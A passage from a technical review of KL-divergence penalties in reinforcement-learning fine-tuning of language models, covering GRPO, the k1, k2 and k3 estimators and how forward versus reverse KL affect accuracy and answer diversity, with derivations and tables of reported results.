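| Equal regard for Christians and Muslims | Total variation converged poorly, because the model began close to the target |
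| Factually consistent summaries | Jensen–Shannon came closer to the target than forward KL |

They conclude that there is "no universally optimal objective", but recommend the Jensen–Shannon divergence as a reasonable default. On the sentiment task, the methods ranked in the same order for models of up to 1.5 billion parameters.

Forward KL training scored poorly even when measured by forward KL, which suggests that noise in training mattered at least as much as the shape of the divergence. Larger batches reduced the noise, but forward KL still lagged. In another check, the policy had the same architecture as the target and could represent it exactly. Forward KL lagged again, while reverse KL lost entropy early in training and later recovered it, as one would expect when the policy can fit the whole target.

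### Filtering out wrong answers

Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, apply this approach to RLVR. Their target is the original model with all wrong answers removed:

p(y) = π_ref(y) v(y) / Z,

where v(y) is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and Z is the original model's chance of being right. The optimum for a reverse KL penalty approaches this same distribution as β goes to zero. Since the target keeps the original proportions among right answers, they blame the loss of diversity on the divergence used to approach it, which is close to the opposite of GX-Chen and colleagues' diagnosis.

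Their method, α-DPG, gives each sampled answer a reward of

(p(y)/π(y))^(1−α) − 1,

capped at 10 because training is unstable at low α without a cap. A wrong answer earns −1 whatever the value of α. A right answer that the policy writes 16 times too rarely earns 3 at α = 0.5, but only 0.003 at α = 0.999, barely more than a right answer at its proper frequency. Near reverse KL, training therefore distinguishes right answers from wrong ones but hardly distinguishes rare right answers from common ones.

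The divergence itself shows the same shift. If a is the policy's share of right answers, and π_right is the policy restricted to those answers, then

D_α(π || p) = (1 − a^α)/(α(1 − α)) + a^α D_α(π_right || p).

The first term measures wrong answers, and the second measures lost variety among correct ones. For a policy that is right 70% of the time, the first term is 0.36 as α approaches 0, 0.65 at α = 0.5 and about 30 at α = 0.99. Over the same values of α, the weight on the second term falls only from 1 to 0.84 to 0.70, so accuracy dominates at high α.

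Kruszewski and colleagues tested the method on formal theorem proving in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. They started from a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, trained it on about 10,000 solvable problems and kept 200 others for testing. The policy generated 256 proofs for each test problem. The last column gives the entropy of the lemmas that the proofs used.

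| Training | pass@1 | pass@256 | Variety of lemmas |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 55.3% | 86.5% | 4.14 |
| GRPO, no KL penalty | 70.0% | 81.0% | 2.60 |
| GRPO, β = 0.1 | 60.7% | 87.0% | 3.94 |
| α = 0 (forward KL) | 61.8% | 88.0% | 3.90 |
| α = 0.25 | 62.0% | 88.5% | 3.87 |
| α = 0.5 | 62.8% | 86.5% | 3.86 |
| α = 0.9 | 67.0% | 86.0% | 3.47 |
| α = 0.96 | 69.6% | 86.0% | 3.16 |
| α = 0.999 | 71.7% | 81.5% | 2.54 |

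Raising α makes the first attempt more reliable and the set of proofs narrower. At α = 0.25, the model solved 15 more problems within 256 attempts than it did after GRPO without a penalty, but its first attempt succeeded less often. Most of the change occurs between α = 0.9 and 1. The experiment covers one starting model and one task, and Kruszewski and colleagues list wider testing as future work.

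### Better results or a different balance

An intermediate divergence would be an improvement if it increased accuracy or variety without reducing the other. The theorem-proving results contain one promising case, α = 0.96, where the first attempt was nearly as reliable as after GRPO without a penalty and the model solved ten more problems within 256 attempts. But at α = 0.97 the model solved nine fewer problems than at 0.96, for a pass@256 of 81.5%. Such a large difference between neighbouring settings suggests that much of the advantage could be chance. The lead of α = 0.25 over forward KL is also small, at one problem.

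Jensen–Shannon has a more consistent record, and researchers have since used it in RLVR and distillation. When Go and colleagues compared divergences on alignment and diversity, no other divergence beat it on both measures in any task. But reverse KL often gave better alignment and forward KL more diversity, so Jensen–Shannon is a good compromise rather than a clear winner. Its advantage over forward KL may come largely from a less noisy gradient, and in f-DPO it hardly differed from reverse KL.

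A fair test would also vary the penalty weight β for each divergence, since a developer can trade accuracy against variety by changing β alone. Wang and colleagues used β = 0.1 for every f-DPO run in their experiment on film reviews, and Kruszewski and colleagues report GRPO at only two penalty weights. When there are only two reward levels, both KLs offer the same set of optimal policies at different values of β. The general formula extends this result to Jensen–Shannon and the α family between the two KLs. Any lasting advantage for one of these divergences as a penalty must therefore come from the path of training or the limits of the network. For their fixed target, Kruszewski and colleagues suggest separating these two causes by starting at a low α and raising it during training. If the final model kept more variety than one trained at the high α throughout, the path would be responsible.

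## Whether training code minimises the divergence it names

The optimal policies derived so far apply when training follows the gradient of the divergence in the objective. In practice, training code estimates that divergence from a few sampled answers, and differentiating even an accurate estimate can give the gradient of the other KL direction. Some experiments labelled "reverse KL" have therefore trained with something closer to forward KL.

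### Three estimators

The exact divergence between two language models is a sum over every possible text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ texts of 100 tokens, so programs sample answers from the policy and average some function of their probabilities. Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, compared three such functions, now known as k1, k2 and k3. For a text y that the policy wrote, let r = π_ref(y)/π(y). Then

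k1 = −ln r,

k2 = ½ (ln r)²,

k3 = r − 1 − ln r.

The first, k1, is the log-ratio used in the reverse KL penalty, so its average is reverse KL. It is noisy because it is negative for many samples, although the divergence never is. k2 is never negative, but its average is a different f-divergence, which is close to KL only when the two models are close. k3 adds r − 1 to k1. The average of r over the policy's own texts is Σ π(y) × π_ref(y)/π(y) = 1, so adding r − 1 leaves the average unchanged. The added term often cancels some of the noise, and k3 is never negative because ln r never exceeds r − 1.

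Schulman tested the estimators on pairs of normal distributions. When the true divergence was 0.005, the standard deviation was 20 times the true value for k1 and 1.42 times for k2 and k3, and k2's average was off by 0.2%. When the true divergence was 0.5, the standard deviations were similar, at 2, 1.73 and 1.7 times the true value for k1, k2 and k3, but k2's average was off by 25%.

The advantage of k3 is not guaranteed. In the earlier example, the reference model uses two words, A and B, equally often, while the policy uses them 90% and 10% of the time. Reverse KL is 0.368 and forward KL is 0.511.

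| | k1 | k2 | k3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value when the policy writes A | 0.588 | 0.173 | 0.143 |
| Value when the policy writes B | −1.609 | 1.295 | 2.391 |
| Average | 0.368 | 0.285 | 0.368 |
| Standard deviation | 0.659 | 0.337 | 0.674 |

Here k3 is slightly noisier than k1, and it does much worse when the policy has dropped a form. If a form's probability has fallen from 10% to 10⁻¹², reverse KL is 0.105, and k1 gives that value on every ordinary answer. k3 gives 0.005 on those answers, because the remaining 0.1 of its average comes from answers the policy produces once in a trillion samples. A training log based on k3 would show about a twentieth of the true divergence.

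Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, offer a less noisy estimator. It still samples answers from the policy, but at each position it computes the exact divergence between the two models' next-token distributions by summing over the vocabulary. In the two-word example this gives 0.368 every time. They prove that the estimate is unbiased and never has higher variance than k1. In tests on a GPT-2 model tuned to write positive film reviews, it was the most stable estimator they tested, while k3's variance could be unbounded. Training with a matching gradient estimate varied less between runs and more often gave the best available reward for a given divergence.

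### How a good estimate gives the wrong gradient

The gradient of an estimator's average, E[k], has two parts, because a change in the parameters also alters which texts the policy writes:

∇E[k] = E[∇k] + E[k ∇log π(y)].

Putting the estimator in the loss gives only the first part, and putting it in the reward gives only the second.

When k1 is used in the loss, its gradient is ∇log π(y), which averages to zero over texts sampled from the policy, so the penalty adds noise but doesn't pull the policy towards the reference. The gradient of k2 is −log r ∇log π(y), which averages to the correct gradient of reverse KL, even though k2 is the only estimator whose value is biased.

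For k3, the reference probabilities are constant, so ∇r = −r ∇log π(y) and

∇k3 = (1 − r) ∇log π(y).

The part without r again averages to zero. In the rest, the policy's probability cancels:

E[∇k3] = −Σ π(y) [π_ref(y)/π(y)] ∇log π(y)

= −Σ π_ref(y) ∇log π(y)

= ∇KL(π_ref || π).

This is the gradient of forward KL, so a program can report an unbiased estimate of reverse KL while its updates reduce forward KL. Tang and Munos (2025) give this derivation in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, though they call KL(π_ref || π) "reverse". *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) reaches the same results for all three estimators.

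Tang and Munos also show that the pull comes entirely from the added term r − 1. Multiplying that term by any constant λ leaves the estimate unbiased but multiplies the forward KL gradient by λ, so a developer who adjusted λ only to reduce noise would unintentionally change the strength of the anchor.

In the two-word example, the correct gradients on the logit of A are 0.198 for reverse KL and 0.400 for forward KL. A positive gradient means training makes A less common, as it should. The placements give the following average gradients.

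| Estimator | In the loss | In the reward | In both |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0 | 0.198 | 0.198 |
| k2 | 0.198 | −0.101 | 0.097 |
| k3 | 0.400 | −0.202 | 0.198 |

With k3 in the reward, the penalty pushes the policy further from the reference. The policy already writes B less often than the reference does, but the penalty is 2.391 for B and only 0.143 for A, so training makes B even rarer. In general, putting k3 in the reward gives the reverse KL gradient minus the forward KL gradient.

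### Answers with many tokens

The derivation treats a whole answer as one choice, but training code usually computes k3 for each token and adds the results. Differentiating that sum gives, on average,

Σ_t E_{y_<t ∼ π} [∇KL(π_ref(· | y_<t) || π(· | y_<t))].

The policy generates the prefixes y_<t, and the reference model weights the possible next tokens. In the true forward KL between whole answers, the reference model would generate the prefixes too. If the policy has stopped opening proofs with a definition, the token-level version can still push it to choose such an opening, but doesn't train it on how those proofs continue. Tang and Munos point out that the expression isn't the gradient of any standard divergence between whole answers.

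Even the push on the opening token is unreliable, because it depends on the policy sampling that token. For a form with probability 10⁻¹², the push to restore it averages 0.1, as under a supervised anchor, but nearly all of that average comes from an enormous update that occurs about once in a trillion samples. Summing exactly over the vocabulary would remove this particular problem.

Differentiating k2 token by token also omits part of the reverse KL gradient. An early token affects which later prefixes the policy reaches, and so affects the penalties there. The full gradient includes this effect by multiplying ∇log π(y_t) by the sum of the log-ratios from position t to the end of the answer, which is what k1 in the reward provides.

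### GRPO's loss and the tests of it

GRPO samples a group of answers to each prompt. It gives every token in an answer the same advantage, Â, which is the answer's reward minus the group average, divided by the group's standard deviation. As *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* sets it out, the published objective averages the following quantity over the tokens of each answer:

min[ρ_t Â, clip(ρ_t, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Â] − β (r_t − 1 − ln r_t).

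Here ρ_t is the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated the answer, and ε limits how much a single update can change this ratio. The last term is k3 in the loss. On fresh samples, GRPO's penalty therefore has the token-level forward KL gradient, although users generally call it a reverse KL penalty.

Tang and Munos simulated training with k3 in the loss, using 100 possible answers and random rewards. The policy approached β π_ref(y)/(Λ − R(y)), the optimum under a forward KL penalty, rather than the exponential reweighting that reverse KL implies. Larger batches brought the policy closer to the forward KL optimum but left a fixed gap to the reverse KL optimum. However, GX-Chen and colleagues proved that the combined updates don't follow a forward KL gradient towards any fixed target.

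The difference was hard to see in ordinary reward training. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics problems, k3 in the loss and the correct token-level gradient gave similar rewards at each level of divergence. Tang and Munos suggest that the policy stayed so close to the reference that the two directions nearly agreed. They then trained the same model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one, starting far from it. The correct gradient steadily reduced reverse KL, while k3 in the loss made little progress. The test measured only reverse KL, which k3 in the loss was not minimising, so it confirms the mismatch but does not show that forward KL is a worse objective.

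### Stability and accuracy

*A Comedy of Estimators* compares k1 and k3 in both placements. Its main experiments trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 7,500 mathematics problems, with β between 0.05 and 1.

| Configuration | Unbiased gradient of reverse KL? | Training |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | Yes | Stable |
| k1 in the loss | No (zero on average) | Often unstable |
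| k3 in the reward | No | Partial or complete collapse at every β |
| k3 in the loss | No (token-level forward KL) | Stable |

These outcomes are consistent with the gradients. Putting k1 in the loss should have the same effect as using no penalty, apart from added noise. Some Qwen runs behaved this way, but the noise destabilised the Llama model at all but one value of β. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) found the same failure in models that generate text by gradually refining it instead of writing from left to right. With k1 in the loss, the policy learned at first and then collapsed, whereas training with k2 was stable.

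Of the two stable configurations, using k1 in the reward led to more accurate models than using k3 in the loss, including on average at β = 0.05.

| Model | Mathematics tests | College physics, chemistry and biology |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 6.2% | 19.1% |
| Llama | 15.9% | 3.7% |

With the Qwen model, using k3 in both the reward and the loss, which restores the correct gradient, also beat using k3 in the loss alone. This supports the view that the gradient mattered more than the choice of estimator. But it doesn't show that reverse KL is the better direction, because the configurations also differ in whether they account for later tokens and in how strongly they pull toward the reference model at a given β. In the two-word example, k3 in the loss pulls twice as hard. Since a smaller β gave higher accuracy in both stable configurations, a stronger pull could explain part of the gap.

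The trained models differed as the derivation predicts. With k3 in the loss, forward KL from the original Qwen model stayed lower and the policy kept more entropy. *A Comedy of Estimators* notes that this doesn't by itself explain the difference in accuracy. A KL penalty also wasn't always useful. A smaller Qwen model was best at predicting the inputs and outputs of programs when trained without one.

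### When the penalty is in the reward but GRPO rescales it

In *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, putting the penalty in the reward made training collapse for all three Qwen models, which seems to contradict these results. The likely reason is that GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, while the main experiments in *A Comedy of Estimators* used RLOO, which only subtracts the average reward of the other answers.

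Suppose GRPO samples two correct answers whose log-ratios add up to 1 and 3, and β is 0.001. Without a penalty, both have a reward of 1 and neither affects training. With the penalty in the reward, they score 0.999 and 0.997, and the rescaling turns these into advantages of +1 and −1. β cancels out, so even this tiny penalty affects training as strongly as the difference between a right and a wrong answer.

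The proposed remedy computes GRPO's advantage from the original reward, then subtracts β times the sum of the log-ratios from the current token onwards. With a 30-billion-parameter model, this reached 45% pass@16 on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, compared with 22% for k3 in the loss. With a 4-billion-parameter model, k3 in the loss did better on the same test, by 51% to 42%. In a small model, using k1 in the sum worked better than using k3. k3 is never negative, so later tokens can only add to the penalty on earlier ones, whereas k1 can also reward them. Subtracting a rough average from k3 did not make it work as well as k1.

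### Samples from an older policy

All of these gradients assume that the current policy wrote the answers. In practice, training programs often make several updates on one batch, or generate answers on separate machines whose copies of the policy lag behind. PyTorch's documentation page *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate* warns that k3 on tokens from any other source is still non-negative but estimates neither direction of KL. In an extreme version of the two-word example, where the samples come from an old policy that still used A and B equally, k3 averages 1.27 instead of 0.368, and k1 averages −0.51.

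GRPO multiplies the advantage by the importance ratio ρ_t to correct for samples drawn from an older policy, but it doesn't multiply the k3 term by ρ_t. *A Comedy of Estimators* reports that *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (2025) shows that multiplying the estimator by ρ_t as well, and differentiating the product, gives the correct token-level gradient of reverse KL. The ratio matters even for fresh samples, where ρ_t equals 1, because its derivative is ∇log π, which supplies the part of the gradient that differentiating k1 or k3 alone leaves out.

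A penalty computed on stale samples can still stabilise training, although it is not exactly the forward or the reverse KL. When answers came from a policy 5 to 20 updates old, k1 in the reward and k3 in the loss both stabilised runs that were unstable without a penalty.

### What to check in an experiment labelled "reverse KL"

A paper's "forward KL" or "reverse KL" label is reliable only if the paper also states which estimator it uses, whether the estimator is in the reward or the loss, and where the samples come from. Putting k1 in the reward on fresh samples gives the gradient of reverse KL over whole answers, provided that no later step rescales the reward. Putting k2 in the loss gives the reverse KL gradient at each token. Putting k3 in the loss gives the forward KL gradient at each token, on prefixes generated by the policy. Option names in code can mislead too. In the training library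 verl, k3+ reports the value of k3 but uses the gradient of k2, so it should be classed as reverse KL.

Whether a study's code minimises the divergence it names often depends on the study's age. InstructGPT used k1 in the reward, so its results concern reverse KL, whereas later studies that copied GRPO's published loss mostly tested the token-level forward version. Few papers describe their estimator as explicitly as *Decoupling KL and Trajectories* (2026), a distillation study, which specifies that its reward is the negative of k1 and that it uses neither k2 nor k3.

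## Loss of diversity

Experiments comparing how much variety a policy keeps under each KL direction have reached opposite conclusions. They disagree partly because they measure variety differently and partly because their training runs differ in ways unrelated to KL direction.

### What the measures record

If a model solves a problem with probability s at each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k independent attempts, called pass@k, is 1 − (1 − s)^k. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of solving each problem in a test at each attempt. Its pass@1 is 20% and its pass@16 is 97%. If training leaves it solving 70% of the problems every time and the others never, pass@1 rises to 70% but pass@16 falls to 70%.

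Pass@k can fall because the policy's answers have become less varied or because it has lost a skill. Pass@1 helps distinguish the two, because losing a skill lowers it, while less varied answers can leave it unchanged.

Entropy has a different weakness, since it counts wrong answers as well as right ones. In *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, for instance, the policy had higher entropy under forward KL but did not solve more problems. In *Beyond Mode Collapse*, a method designed to preserve variety had lower entropy than GRPO but found better solutions when given sixteen attempts. The paper suggests that GRPO's extra entropy came from uncertainty about individual words rather than a wider range of strategies.

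Counting distinct kinds of answer measures diversity more directly. Li and colleagues built a model that wrote database queries in five styles, trained it further with a reward, and sampled 32 answers to each question. After training with a reverse KL penalty, most answers were in a single style, whereas several styles remained with forward KL. If the styles were equally accurate, the collapse to one style must have come from the path of training, as in the task of choosing 1 or 2.

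### Rehearsing the starting model's correct answers

The main experiments by Li and colleagues use the anchor dataset described earlier, which holds the starting model's own correct answers. To build it, they have the starting model answer each training question eight times. A question counts as mastered if at least six answers are right, or seven for the stronger Qwen model. They then sample one more answer to each mastered question and keep the question only if that answer is also right.

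The policy trains on unmastered questions with the ordinary reward and no KL penalty. On mastered questions, it receives no reward and trains only on stored answers, using forward KL. A second version uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence on the same stored answers. Neither version needs a reference model in memory during training. Because the stored answers are all correct, the anchor is close to the starting model with its wrong answers removed, like the filtered targets described earlier.

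Li and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on Bird, a set of questions answered by writing database queries in SQL. They counted 2,248 of the 8,958 training questions as mastered. They tested the resulting models on held-out Bird questions, a second SQL benchmark, Spider, and six mathematics tests. "First answer" in the table is the score when the model always picks its most probable next token. The mathematics column averages pass@k over the six tests, with 8 to 64 attempts per problem.

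| Training | Bird, first answer | Bird, pass@16 | Spider, first answer | Spider, pass@16 | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 42.4 | 75.0 | 71.0 | 93.2 | 60.35 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 58.5 | 67.7 | 73.0 | 80.6 | 52.37 |
| DAPO, no penalty | 60.0 | 69.0 | 71.1 | 76.7 | 52.63 |
| Reverse KL | 60.0 | 71.8 | 71.0 | 80.6 | 48.45 |
| Forward KL | 60.4 | 71.6 | 77.4 | 85.7 | 60.98 |
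| Jensen–Shannon | 62.8 | 72.4 | 76.0 | 84.1 | 60.23 |

DAPO is a variant of GRPO that drops the KL penalty and lets each update raise a token's probability by more than GRPO allows. The three runs with a divergence term used DAPO's settings, so DAPO is the fairest baseline for them.

The Spider results show narrowing most clearly. After DAPO, the first answer was as good as before training, but pass@16 had fallen by 16.5 points. The mathematics results are harder to interpret because they don't include single-attempt scores and may reflect a loss of mathematical skill rather than variety.

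Li and colleagues write that reverse KL "actively accelerates this decay". Compared with DAPO, however, reverse KL raised pass@16 by 2.8 points on Bird and 3.9 on Spider. Only the mathematics average fell, by 4.2 points, with the largest drop on a test of olympiad problems, from 44.4 to 33.8. Both anchors used only SQL questions, so any effect on mathematics had to come through the parameters that the two skills share. The usual argument about covering or seeking modes does not predict that effect.

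On Bird itself, forward and reverse KL differed by 0.2 points at sixteen attempts. That difference means little, because Li and colleagues ran each method three times and selected models by their pass@16 on Bird. A gap appeared with more attempts. By 256 attempts, GRPO and DAPO had levelled off at about 75%, reverse KL did somewhat better than GRPO, and the two rehearsal methods did better still.

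### What else changed along with the direction

The forward and reverse runs differed in several ways besides direction.

| | Reverse KL run | Forward KL run |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with a penalty | all | mastered only |
| Questions with a reward | all | unmastered only |
| Answers used for the penalty | right and wrong | right only |
| Who wrote those answers | the current policy | the starting model |

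Other runs by Li and colleagues help separate these factors. In one, the Jensen–Shannon term has a weight of only 0.01 and so has little influence, which means the run mainly shows the effect of removing mastered questions from reward training. Its pass@16 was 68.1 on Bird and 80.8 on Spider, compared with 69.0 and 76.7 for DAPO. Removing the easy questions may therefore explain about 4 of the 9 points by which forward KL beat DAPO on Spider.

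They also tested the α family on stored answers to mastered questions, keeping the rest of the setup the same as in the forward KL run. The results are below. As before, α = 0 is forward KL and α = 1 is reverse KL.

| Divergence on stored answers | Bird, pass@16 | Spider, pass@16 | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.8 | 69.1 | 80.1 | 57.90 |
| α = 0.5 | 69.8 | 82.5 | 56.62 |
| α = 0.2 | 70.4 | 83.6 | 58.82 |
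| Forward KL | 71.6 | 85.7 | 60.98 |

At α = 0.8 the divergence is still fairly close to reverse KL, yet the mathematics score was 9.5 points higher than in the ordinary reverse KL run. That is about three quarters of the gap between the reverse and forward runs, so most of the mathematics gain seems to come from the arrangement rather than the divergence. On Spider, however, changing the arrangement made almost no difference, and the score rose only as α moved towards forward KL.

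Even the Spider trend may partly reflect the strength of the anchor. All four runs used a weight of 0.01, but the pull at that weight depends on the divergence. Differentiating the formulas shows that forward KL raises the log-probability of a stored answer with a constant strength of 1. At α = 0.8, the upward pull never exceeds about 0.4, and it fades to zero as the policy's probability of giving the answer approaches zero. Strength also mattered for Jensen–Shannon. When Li and colleagues raised its weight from 0.01 to 0.2, pass@16 rose from 68.1 to 72.4 on Bird and from 80.8 to 84.1 on Spider.

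Another problem is that Li and colleagues do not name the estimator in their reverse KL baseline. They say only that the implementation is consistent with standard GRPO, which puts k3 in the loss. If the baseline did the same, the experiment compared forward KL on stored correct answers with token-level forward KL on the policy's own answers. This is likely but not certain, because they trained with verl, which also offers k3+.

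The baseline's penalty had a weight of 0.01. Li and colleagues report that with weights above 0.02, the policy no longer learned the task better than DAPO. Choosing the weight this way is sensible for accuracy on Bird, but a stronger penalty might have preserved more on Spider or in mathematics.

### How much to rehearse

Using the Jensen–Shannon version, Li and colleagues also varied the threshold for calling a question mastered. In the "all questions" run, every training question had both a reward and a stored answer.

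| Threshold | Questions with stored answers | Bird, first answer | Bird, pass@16 | Spider, first answer | Spider, pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 8 right | 692 | 61.4 | 73.5 | 75.4 | 87.2 |
| 7 of 8 | 1,529 | 61.3 | 73.6 | 75.1 | 87.2 |
| 6 of 8 | 2,248 | 62.8 | 72.4 | 76.0 | 84.1 |
| 5 of 8 | 3,175 | 60.2 | 74.0 | 74.3 | 88.9 |
| All questions | 8,958 | 57.4 | 76.6 | 71.8 | 90.3 |

Rehearsing every question gave the highest pass@16 on both benchmarks, and on Bird it beat the starting model's 75.0. But first answers on Bird were worse than after GRPO without a penalty. Li and colleagues suggest that the policy could satisfy both the reward and the anchor by copying the stored answer, without learning anything new. They also object that if the starting model solved a question only once in eight attempts, there is only one correct answer to store, and it may be unrepresentative.

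This run helps in judging the main comparison because it applied both the reward and the anchor to every question, as the reverse KL run did. At sixteen attempts it scored 4.8 points higher than the reverse KL run on Bird and 9.7 points higher on Spider, so rehearsal's advantage in pass@16 did not come from confining the anchor to mastered questions. The two runs still differ in the anchor's divergence, its strength and the source of its answers.

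At the strictest threshold, the run stored answers for fewer than 8% of the questions, but it kept all eight correct answers to each of those questions. Its pass@16 was higher than that of the run with the 6 of 8 threshold, which stored answers for more than three times as many questions. Storing several answers to a few questions may therefore preserve variety better than storing one answer to each of many questions, although the experiment did not vary the number of questions and the number of answers per question separately.

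### Results in mathematics

Li and colleagues then trained two models on mathematics. The table averages results over seven tests.

| Training | Llama, pass@k | Llama, single-attempt accuracy | Qwen, pass@k | Qwen, single-attempt accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.06 | 20.01 | 65.39 | 22.26 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 51.80 | 20.94 | 67.71 | 41.43 |
| Reverse KL | 49.64 | 20.13 | 68.01 | 40.59 |
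| Forward KL | 54.44 | 21.31 | 70.39 | 41.38 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 54.23 | 22.06 | 70.74 | 42.33 |

With the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, every method raised pass@k above the starting level, so there was no overall collapse to prevent. Forward KL beat reverse KL by an average of 2.4 points. This lead comes entirely from the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions, where forward KL solved two and three more problems respectively. The differences on the other five tests cancel out. Five problems were enough to produce the gap because the average gives each AIME competition, which has 30 problems, the same weight as a test with hundreds.

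The Llama result is stronger, with forward KL leading by 4.8 points overall and by 5.2 points on 674 olympiad problems. Reward training had barely improved the model's single-attempt accuracy, so preserving its existing abilities helped more than learning new ones.

Li and colleagues also trained a 32-billion-parameter SQL model. With forward KL, its pass@16 on Bird was 80.8, compared with 79.8 before training and 79.2 with DAPO. They did not report a reverse KL run at this size.

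### Forward KL on the policy's own answers

*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* compares forward and reverse KL without stored answers, which removes several of the differences above. It starts from a small model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, and trains it on about 12,000 mathematics problems. Both penalties use the k3 estimator and include each token's effect on later ones. The pass@16 results were as follows.

| Test | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
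|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 75.6 | 84.8 |
| AIME 2024 | 22.3 | 32.2 |
| AIME 2025 | 18.9 | 11.8 |
| AMC 2023 | 70.6 | 79.2 |
| OlympiadBench | 53.1 | 58.6 |
| MinervaMath | 46.4 | 48.0 |

Reverse KL had a higher pass@16 than forward KL on five of the six tests, with an average of 52.4 against 47.8. GRPO without a penalty averaged 49.5, so forward KL did worse on average than having no anchor. This is the opposite of Li's result, and forward KL is supposed to improve pass@16.

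However, the result depends on the estimator. When the researchers subtracted a rough average from k3, reverse KL's lead shrank to 1.5 points. The gap between k1 and k3 was also larger for forward KL than for reverse KL.

It is also unclear exactly what the forward run penalised. The paper gives two formulas for a forward version of k3 and does not specify which one the experiment used. With ratio u = π_ref(y)/π(y), they are

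u log u − u + 1 and 1/u + log u − 1.

The first formula averages to forward KL on answers from the policy, but the second does so only on answers from the reference model. On the policy's own answers, the second averages to chi-squared minus reverse KL, which penalises added strings very heavily and is not a mass-covering anchor. The experiment shows that one penalty labelled "forward" did worse, but it is weak evidence about forward KL in general.

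### Matching rewards within a group

*Beyond Mode Collapse* approximates forward KL in another way, without reference to the starting model. For each prompt, the policy writes a group of eight answers. The program gives each answer i a target share

p_i = exp(R_i/τ) / Σ_j exp(R_j/τ),

where R_i is its reward and τ sets how sharply the target favours better answers. It then computes the policy's own relative preference,

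q_i = exp(ℓ_i) / Σ_j exp(ℓ_j),

where ℓ_i is the average log-probability per token of answer i. Training adds the mean squared difference between p and q to the GRPO loss.

Suppose two answers have equal rewards and average log-probabilities of −0.1 and −0.7. Their shares under q are about 0.65 and 0.35, while the target is 0.5 each, so training raises the probability of the less likely answer. The method therefore evens out the shares of equally good answers, as the adjusted rewards of GX-Chen and colleagues do. With the main setting of τ = 1/15, an answer whose reward is 0.1 higher than another's gets about 4.5 times the other's target share.

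The test problems, such as finding a short route through a set of cities, had many valid solutions but few good ones. The quality score compared each valid solution with a standard algorithm's solution and was zero for invalid ones.

| Test | GRPO | With matching |
|---|---|---|
| Optimisation problems as text, quality | 40.1 | 43.9 |
| Optimisation problems as images, quality | 38.4 | 43.1 |
| Mathematics, average accuracy | 42.5 | 44.5 |

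Within sixteen attempts, GRPO found a valid solution to 96.0% of the image problems and matching found one to 97.9%, but quality reached only 51.9 with GRPO and 58.3 with matching. This suggests that the matched policy's attempts differed in useful ways, while GRPO's tended to repeat similar solutions.

The paper attributes the gain to replacing reverse KL with forward KL, but its experiments do not isolate that change. All methods ran with the KL penalty to the reference model set to zero, so no run had a reverse KL anchor. The added loss is a squared error, which the researchers chose because forward KL could give very large gradients. The squared error and both directions of KL are all zero at the same point, where q equals p. The new target is the more obvious difference, and the results depended heavily on its shape. On the image problems, changing τ from 1/15 to 1/20 reduced quality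 from 43.1 to 38.2, slightly below GRPO.

The target covers only answers that the policy has just written, so this method can slow the loss of a rare solution but can't restore one that the policy no longer produces. Stored answers can restore such a solution.

### Why a policy narrows without a penalty

*Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) helps to explain when a KL term preserves variety. This theoretical study treats planning as finding a path through a network of points. A small transformer first learns from example paths, then trains on a reward of 1 for every valid path and 0 for anything else.

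They prove that, without a KL penalty, the policy tends to narrow even after it has stopped making mistakes. At each point, let C be the set of valid next steps and f_k the logit of step k. Once the policy chooses only valid steps, its divergence from an even choice among them is

KL(even || π) = log Σ_k exp(f_k) − (average of f_k over C) − log |C|.

All valid steps earn the same reward, so the average change in the logits is zero, but each update still raises the probability of the step the policy sampled. The divergence is a convex function of the logits, and random changes with an average of zero can't lower the expected value of a convex function. For example, if a policy chooses evenly between two steps, an update on either one makes the choice uneven.

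In the experiments, the policy reached 100% accuracy on the training pairs but kept losing variety until it wrote only one path for each pair of points. Accuracy on new pairs eventually fell as well. The proof assumes that every correct answer receives a positive reward signal. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so its updates vanish when all the answers in a group are right, and this form of drift should then stop. GRPO can still lose variety earlier, while some answers are wrong.

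With a reverse KL penalty, the probability of each next step that has not already fallen to zero follows the exponential reweighting derived earlier, with the step's chance of leading to a valid path in place of the reward. Steps with the same chance therefore keep their relative probabilities from the starting model. Despite its reputation, reverse KL preserves diversity here, but only the diversity that the starting model had.

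A KL penalty also preserves wrong steps. If the starting model chooses a valid step half the time and all other steps fail, a penalty with β = 1 leaves 27% of choices wrong, and one with β = 0.2 leaves 0.7% wrong. In the experiments, a stronger penalty gave more distinct paths but lower training accuracy. Wang and colleagues conclude that a KL penalty helps when the starting model is capable but can limit learning when that model is weak.

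### What the starting model has to lose

The same reasoning fits most of the results on forward KL. The next table shows how pass@k changed when models trained without a penalty, and how much each KL direction then raised or lowered it. The baseline is DAPO for the SQL runs and Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and GRPO for the other two.

| Model and test | Change without a penalty | Effect of forward KL | Effect of reverse KL |
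|---|---|---|---|
| Llama trained on SQL, Spider | −16.5 | +9.0 | +3.9 |
| Llama trained on SQL, mathematics | −7.7 | +8.4 | −4.2 |
| Llama trained on SQL, Bird | −6.0 | +2.6 | +2.8 |
| Llama trained on mathematics | −3.3 | +2.6 | −2.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, mathematics | +2.6 | +2.4 | 0.0 |
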